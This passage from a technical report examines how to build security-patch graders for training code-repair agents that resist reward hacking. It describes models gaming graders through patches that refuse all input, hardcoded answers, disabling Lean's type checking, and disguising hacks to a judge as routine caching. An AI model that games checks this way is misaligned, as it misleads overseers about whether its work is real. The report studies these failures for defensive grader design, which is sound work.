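Some of these misses could happen because the attacker and the patcher overlook the same attacks. In hutool, one model wrote an exploit for one path, closed that path and then failed to find the others. If the model tends to overlook a type of attack, more rounds won't help, and training would consistently reward patches that leave it open. A misleading description can also make both agents miss an attack, since both work from it. When Le and colleagues told the GPT-5.4 attacker to look for the wrong type of weakness, its success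 rate fell from 27% to 17%. A different attacker model might miss different attacks, but P2Patch used the same model in both roles throughout.

The patcher could also win by refusing all input, as agents did in CyberChainBench, and such a patch would score 100% on both held-out sets. In P2Patch, only the project's tests and the human reviewers could catch it. When GPT-5.6-luna, a cheap model, ran the system, 92 of its patches passed every automatic check, and the reviewers rejected 26 of them. They rejected one of the 99 from Claude Haiku 4.5. The reviewers also look for faults such as weakened defences and deleted tests, so some of the 26 may not have broken the program. But nobody can read every attempt in a reinforcement learning run, so all 26 would have earned the full reward in training.

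The reward that Le and colleagues used has a similar weakness. It adds a unit-test score and a security score, each worth up to 0.5, and gives the full security score unless an attack succeeds. A program that does nothing fails the unit tests but still gets 0.5, the same as a program that passes every unit test but is successfully attacked. Multiplying the two scores, as CyberChainBench does for smart contracts, would give both programs zero.

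Cost is another obstacle to using these attacks as a reward. The exploit and the loop added $1.64 per CVE. At that price, attacking 16 attempted patches for each of 1,000 tasks would cost about $26,000 for one pass through the training set. The actual cost would be lower, because a reward would need only the attacks and part of the $1.64 went to correcting the patch.

### Training the attacker and the patcher together

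A patcher that trains against an unchanging attacker can learn that attacker's habits, and an obvious answer is to train both. No published project appears to have done this for vulnerability repair. The nearest example is *GPT-Red* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to train an attacking model and a varied group of defending language models at the same time. The defenders became more robust to attacks that were not part of their training. The attacker in *GPT-Red* targets the defending models themselves, whereas in repair the target is a new program every time, so the attacker would have to find a new exploit for each patch.

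If the attacker were trained with a reward for each success, it would also produce more of any invalid attack that the checks missed. In the repository experiments by Le and colleagues, automatic checks discarded 11% of the attack scripts, even though nobody had trained that attacker to win. Some scripts had replaced the function they were supposed to attack, and for others the record didn't show that the function had caused the reported effect. P2Patch relies partly on an instruction in the prompt to ensure that a bypass exploits the same flaw, so a trained attacker could collect rewards by reporting unrelated bugs.

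An attacker can also be too strong. Heldt and colleagues had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol attack and repair the same software over many rounds, with the attacker able to read each patch. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender changed the code. These wins are not necessarily 115 separate bypasses, because a win could also mean that the repair didn't build or had broken the program, and successive rounds were not independent. But if repairs earned a training reward as rarely as the defender won here, about three quarters of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, and GRPO would learn nothing from those groups.

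Running every exploit found against one patch on all the other patches in its group would make the reward more consistent and take less compute. In the earlier group of ten patches, five were overfitted. Suppose those five have the same hole and an attack on any one of them succeeds 40% of the time. With shared exploits, there is a 92% chance that at least one attack succeeds and all five patches lose their reward. Without sharing, each would keep its reward 60% of the time. The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge did something similar when they ran each team's patches against the other teams' inputs. Sharing would not help if the attacker never finds the hole.

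## Building a security grader that is harder to game

Besides replaying the exploit, a grader can run more inputs, compare the patched program with a correct one, or examine the code without running it. The table compares nine signals by the bad patches they catch, the good patches they reject, the resources they need, and the ways a model trained against them could still cheat.

| Signal | Catches | Wrongly rejects | Cost | Remaining way to cheat |
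|---|---|---|---|---|
| One replayed exploit | patches that do nothing | almost nothing | one run | block that input |
| Several exploits | many overfitted fixes | little, if all use the same flaw | writing the exploits | block the listed attacks |
| Fuzzing after the patch | nearby crashes, new memory errors | sound patches in programs with other bugs | minutes of computing per patch | refuse all input |
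| Developers' tests for the fix | wrong results on the exploit input | sound patches that differ in detail | cheap to run, but many flaws have none | hardcode the tested answers |
| Comparison with the reference patch | changed behaviour | valid alternative fixes | a checked reference and many inputs | repeat the reference's mistakes |
| Tests of a stated security property | attacks by any route the tests try | little, if the property is right | stating the property and writing attacks | satisfy it only on tested inputs |
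| Static analysis | known dangerous patterns | safe code that looks dangerous | slow, often needs a full build | rewrite the pattern, keep the flaw |
| Language-model judge | incomplete or suspicious patches | sound patches it misreads | one or more model calls | write a convincing explanation |
| Formal proof | every violation of the proved property | sound patches the prover can't handle | modelling the program | weaken the property or add assumptions |

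A patch that makes the program refuse every input can pass checks based on exploits, fuzzing, static analysis or proofs of memory safety. A grader should therefore also check that legitimate use still works, and require a patch to pass both kinds of check.

### Fuzzing and comparing program state

AutoPatchBench, which Meta released in 2025, has 136 flaws in C and C++ programs and applies two checks after replay. A fuzzer first attacks the patched program for ten minutes. A script then compares the patched program's internal state with that of the developers' repaired version. The two patches may edit different functions, so the script finds the nearest function through which the program reaches both edits. It runs both versions in a debugger on the fuzzer's inputs and compares the arguments, return values and local variables in that function's caller.

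In a trial on 113 of the simpler flaws, Gemini 1.5 Pro stopped the crash in 61.1% of cases, but its patch also passed both further checks in only 5.3% of cases. The models in the trial are old, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The trial is more useful as a test of the checks. Security experts reviewed 44 patches by Llama 4 Maverick that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing, and they rejected 39. The state comparison caught 32 of those 39 and accepted all five patches that the experts accepted, so seven of the 12 patches it passed were wrong.

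Shen and colleagues object that comparing function state may reject good patches, because equivalent programs can have different intermediate states. Suppose the caller of the example function owned the eight-byte buffer and had filled it with the letter x. Given the word "hi", Meta's bounded copy writes the two letters and fills the rest with zeros. A patch that checks the length and then calls `strcpy` writes the two letters and one zero, leaving five x's behind. Both versions print "hi", but a comparison of all eight bytes would show a difference. Meta's trial produced no false rejections of this kind, but it included only five good patches, too few to rule out the problem. A check that wrongly rejected 40% of good patches would still accept all five about 8% of the time. PatchBench avoids this problem by comparing the program's final output.

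AutoPatchBench also treats the behaviour as unchanged if the comparison times out on both the repaired version and the model's patched version. This makes a benchmark only slightly inaccurate, but in training, if the repaired version always timed out on some task, the grader would reward any patch slow enough to time out too.

A newly found flaw usually has no reference patch. *DeepDiff* (2026) addresses this case and warns that a patch can pass the build, the tests and replay by rejecting all inputs or turning them into one harmless value. A grader could instead compare the patched program with the unpatched one, since a patch should normally preserve behaviour on inputs that do not trigger the flaw. Like CyberChainBench's record of past transactions, this comparison would catch a patch that makes the program refuse everything, but it would miss the bad PHP patch. It could also penalise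 a correct mruby fix for changing answers that had been silently wrong.

Using fuzzing as a reward takes a lot of compute. At ten minutes per attempt, one pass through 1,000 training tasks with 16 attempts each needs about 2,700 machine-hours. PatchBench fuzzes the vulnerable program in advance and replays the stored inputs on each patch, which uses far less compute and gives more consistent verdicts. Stored inputs are less likely than fresh fuzzing to reach a bug that the patch introduced, but fresh fuzzing can fail a patch because of an unrelated bug. Meta reduced that risk by keeping only flaws whose official fix survived a fuzzing run.

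### Tests and verdicts written by language models

A flaw often comes with one exploit and no other test, so a developer may ask a language model to write more. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* measured how often such tests are wrong. Of 105 generated tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the correct patch. Some imported a module from the wrong place, and at least one asserted the opposite of the documented behaviour. A grader that included these tests would reject correct patches. Running every new test on the reference patch first takes little computation and lets the developer remove the tests that fail.

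A test that passes on the reference patch may still fail to catch any bad patch, so Rajan used a language model to judge whether each surviving test would reject the bad patch it was meant to block. Of the model's positive verdicts, 42 could be checked by running the tests, and 16 of those (38%) were wrong because the bad patch also passed. In a run that skipped the check on the reference patch, the model classified seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

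The experiment covered only eight hackable tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, wrote the tests. Rajan's later pipeline, which checks every test by running it, produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set. Model-written tests can therefore be useful if the developer runs them on both a correct and a wrong fix.

The 38% measures verdicts about tests, so a judge may misjudge security patches at a different rate. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) give more relevant evidence in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether code contains a stated type of weakness. On average over four benchmarks, it found 81% of the vulnerable code, but 41% of its alarms were false. GPT-4.1 found 76%, with the same share of false alarms.

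Wu and colleagues considered using static analysis as the reward instead, but rejected it because the tools cover only certain weaknesses and languages, take too long to run on thousands of attempts per training step, and often need code that compiles. Wei and colleagues note that a model judging a patch by reading it usually misses problems that appear only when the code runs.

A judge that looks only for vulnerabilities will approve empty code. To discourage this, Wu and colleagues add a reward for code that is between 30% shorter and 50% longer than the original model's answer. They use it for writing new code, and it would do little for repair. In the five-line example function, the patch that refuses any input longer than three characters adds two lines, or 40%, so it would receive the full reward for length even though it breaks ordinary use.

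### What a proof covers

A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible input. One way to get a proof is with an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist.

Let *n* be the length of the input to the example function. `strcpy` writes to positions 0 through *n*, and the buffer ends at position 7, so the copy overflows if *n* ≥ 8. For the patch that refuses inputs above 32 characters, the solver looks for an *n* that satisfies both *n* ≤ 32 and *n* ≥ 8. Any solution, such as *n* = 8, is a new exploit. The bounded copy writes to positions 0 through 7 whatever the input, so the solver can prove for every length at once that the copy doesn't overflow.

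The patch that refuses inputs above three characters also passes, because no *n* is both at most 3 and at least 8. To reject it, the developer has to state a second property, that every input of up to seven characters appears unchanged in the output.

The proof of the bounded copy assumes that `strncpy` follows its specification, that the input ends in a zero byte, and that the compiler translates the code faithfully. It covers only this function, so the program would still be vulnerable if another function had the same flaw. In a large program, someone would also have to model the surrounding code, which is much harder than this toy case suggests. PVBench, PatchBench and AutoPatchBench all evaluate patches by running programs, and published examples of a language model's security patch with a complete proof are hard to find.

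A model trained to produce proofs could cheat by changing what it has to prove. If it writes the assumptions, it can assume that inputs never exceed seven characters. It can also tamper with the checker. Rajan reports that Terminal-Bench 4.1 accepted a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, after a custom proof step had disabled type checking in Lean's kernel, which verifies proofs. The grader therefore has to supply the property and the assumptions itself and run the checker where the submission can't alter it.

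### Several signals in one system

CodeMender, a repair agent from Google DeepMind (2025), combines static analysis, fuzzing, SMT solvers and differential testing, which compares the behaviour of two versions of a program. A language model also compares the original and modified code for signs of broken behaviour, and the agent uses its comments to correct the patch. Only patches that pass the automatic checks go to a person for review. Google DeepMind's requirements for a patch include fixing the root cause, working correctly and following the project's style.

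Expert Insights' *Google DeepMind Unveils AI Agent That Finds and Fixes Code Vulnerabilities* reports that CodeMender delivered 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. This is evidence that the system can produce fixes for large projects, but it doesn't measure how many bad patches the automatic checks passed to the reviewers or how many good ones they discarded.

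People can review 72 patches, but not every attempt in a large training run. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes an open-weight coding model, reports one such run of more than 100 million attempts in four weeks. At that scale, automatic checks have to replace human reviewers, and the model has many chances to find faults in those checks.

### Keeping the grader out of the agent's reach

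Good checks are useless if the agent can alter them or read the answer. Several measures reduce that risk:

- The grader takes only the patch from the agent's container and applies it to a clean copy of the project in a fresh container. Altered commands and background processes stay behind. Reflection AI graded software tasks in a separate environment for this reason.
- It restores the official tests and removes new files that the test runner would load automatically. Restoring the tests alone would not have stopped the `conftest.py` attack on SWE-bench Verified.
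- It compiles the program with its own settings and rejects edits that disable or redirect the sanitizer.
- The agent's container has no network access, no installed copy of the repaired software and no history from which the agent could recover the fix.
- The held-out exploits and tests never enter the agent's container.

A check that produces no clear result should also earn no credit. Exploit replay is especially prone to giving such credit because it counts the absence of a crash as success, and nothing crashes if the program fails to start or the exploit file is missing. Rajan found a similar fault in an early version of his pipeline, where the script silently dropped any part of a patch that didn't apply and ran the tests anyway. He recommends counting errors and skipped checks as failures. Reflection AI has a setting that fails the attempt if a request to its judge still fails after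 retries.

In reinforcement learning, a zero caused by a broken harness is also harmful, because it teaches the model to avoid a patch that may be correct. The grader can tell a broken harness from a bad patch by running the exploit on the unpatched program in the same session. If the exploit works there but the patched program won't start or times out, the patch is probably responsible and should get zero. If the exploit also fails on the unpatched program, the harness is broken, and the developer can leave the task out of that training step.

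Developers can test a grader before using it in training. For its command-line tasks, Reflection AI required the reference solution to earn full reward in all five runs and a script that did nothing to earn zero in all five. It then had an agent try to hack the tasks and removed every task the agent hacked. For software tasks, another agent listed the requirements in the task description before reading the hidden tests, then looked for any that the tests didn't check. For a repair grader, a developer could keep a set of known bad patches, such as a guard at the crash site and an early return, and confirm that the grader rejects each one.

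Testing a grader on one correct solution isn't enough to show that it accepts all correct solutions. Zhong and colleagues checked their repaired KernelBench verifier against only the reference solution, so they missed that the repairs also blocked a legitimate PyTorch function that the reference didn't use.

Reflection AI adds a judge after the tests. It reads each passing submission and the test code, and gives zero reward to any submission it classifies as a successful hack. Because the judge can only reject, it cannot admit a patch that failed the tests, but it can mistakenly reject a good one. Training on its verdicts may also teach a model to make hacks look legitimate.

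### Repairing graders during training

Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, compared using a judge to penalise suspected hacks with repairing the grader. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a mixture of honest and hacking examples, then trained it with GRPO on 256 Python tasks whose graders had deliberate weaknesses, such as tests the model could edit or answers it could read. Without countermeasures, hacks made up 36.9% of attempts over the whole run and 66% in the last ten steps.

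When a judge read the model's reasoning and code and penalised hacks, the model learned to describe them as routine engineering. In one attempt, it loaded the test answers from a file and called this preheating a cache. The judge eventually caught less than 1% of hacks. A judge that read only the code stopped the hacking but wrongly flagged 5.6% of valid solutions. Removing every task with a flagged attempt left only five of the 256 tasks by step 55, because each visit to a task produced 16 attempts and a single false alarm was enough to remove it.

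Lu and colleagues instead leave the reward for the suspicious attempt unchanged and repair the grader for later steps. A detector looks for evidence in what the code did when it ran, such as reading a file of answers. A larger model then proposes a change to the grader, which takes effect only if it passes three automatic checks:

1. The task description and the existing scored assertions are unchanged.
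2. The suspicious solution now fails.
3. The reference solution and earlier solutions that raised no alarm still pass.

These checks also limit the damage from false alarms. If a suspicious solution is valid, a change that makes it fail should also make the reference solution fail, so the checks reject the change. The detector raised 448 false alarms, and the checks rejected every resulting change.

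Hacking fell to 0.06% of attempts. On 120 new tasks with unrepaired graders, the model honestly solved 46.7% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, compared with 21.7% without a countermeasure and 39.2% with the code-only judge.

Another 32 tasks are closer to exploit replay. Their graders had only two or three test cases and no planted loophole. In one task, both test cases happened to have the answer 1, and the model learned to return 1 for every number of the same form. To find such shortcuts, the system generated new inputs and compared the outputs of the solutions that had passed. When the outputs differed, at least one solution was wrong, and the system used the reference solution's answer to create a new test. Hacking on these tasks fell from 22.3% to 2.1%.

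The same method could find overfitted security fixes when some patches in a group crash on a new input and others do not. If all 16 patches had the same guard in the same place, it would find nothing without other evidence. Lu and colleagues also check unanimous answers against the task description.

The study used one small model, single-turn tasks and mostly planted loopholes, so its percentages may not carry over to agents that repair large programs. When the graders were repaired after a model had already learned to cheat, hacking on the training tasks stopped within two steps, but the model still hacked in 86% of its attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders.

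### Secrecy and feedback

A repair agent works better if it can test its edits. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a verifier compiles the program after each edit, replays the exploit and runs the existing tests. If a check fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again, for up to 150 turns. The run ends as soon as a patch passes all three checks, so the agent has no reason to look further for an overfitted fix.

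Held-out exploits would stop being an independent test if their results were added to this feedback. Suppose the hidden test for the example function is a string of 20 letters, and the agent learns only whether its patch passed. A limit of 32 fails, so the agent tries 16, which passes even though strings of 8 to 16 letters still overflow the buffer. The agent has fitted its patch to the hidden string without seeing it.

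A training reward gives the model the same kind of information. If the grader always tries 20 letters, every limit below 20 earns full reward, and over many steps the model may learn to choose such limits. Keeping the tests out of the container prevents the agent from reading them, but not from learning about them through the reward. The grader also has to vary its tests, and the developer should reserve some exploits solely for the final evaluation.

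Even when tests are hidden, the model must be able to work out what they require. Reflection AI used a judge to look for tests that reject reasonable readings of the task. Where practical, the judge wrote an alternative solution and ran it to confirm the problem. Attackers who help to build the grader, however, are more useful when they can see it. Zhong and colleagues let their attacker read the verifier. On Terminal Bench, the resulting repairs cut the success rate of a stronger model that could not read the verifier from 39% to 17%.

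### A grader for the buffer overflow

A grader for the example function can combine these measures. The task description tells the agent that inputs of up to seven characters must print as before, and that the function may shorten or refuse longer ones. The agent gets the 64-letter exploit and a sanitizer build. The grader then works as follows:

1. It applies the complete patch to a clean copy, rejects edits outside the function's source file or edits that disable the sanitizer, and compiles the program with its own settings. A failure earns zero.
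2. It runs the 64 letters on the unpatched program. If the sanitizer reports no overflow, the harness is broken and the attempt doesn't count.
3. It runs the patched program on strings of random letters, one for every length from 0 to 200 and one of 1,000 letters. A sanitizer report, a crash or a timeout earns zero.
4. It checks that every string of up to seven letters appears unchanged in the output.

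The reward is 1 if the patch passes everything and 0 otherwise. Six patches would fare as follows:

| Patch | 64 letters A | Lengths 8 to 200 | 1,000 letters | Up to 7 letters | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded copy | safe | safe | safe | printed | 1 |
| Refuse above 7, then `strcpy` | safe | safe | safe | printed | 1 |
| Refuse above 32 | safe | overflow at 8 to 32 | safe | printed | 0 |
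| Refuse above 3 | safe | safe | safe | 4 to 7 missing | 0 |
| Enlarge the buffer to 128 bytes | safe | overflow from 128 | overflow | printed | 0 |
| Refuse only the known exploit | safe | overflow | overflow | printed | 0 |

All six patches pass exploit replay. One of them refuses inputs longer than seven letters and prints nothing, while Meta's fix prints the first seven letters. Comparing outputs with Meta's fix would therefore reject that patch. The task description allows either behavior, so the grader accepts both.

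This grader can safely show the agent an example that failed, such as a string of 20 letters. It tests every length again on the next submission, so lowering the limit to 16 doesn't help. The remaining gap is a patch whose guard depends on the text itself. If a patch let one particular 20-letter string through to `strcpy`, tests with random letters would almost certainly miss it. The solver could find that case if its model included the guard.

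For most real flaws, checking legitimate behaviour is the hard part. A grader for PHP's `range()` could try every combination of endpoint types as easily as this one tries every length, but someone would have to work out the correct list or error for each combination.
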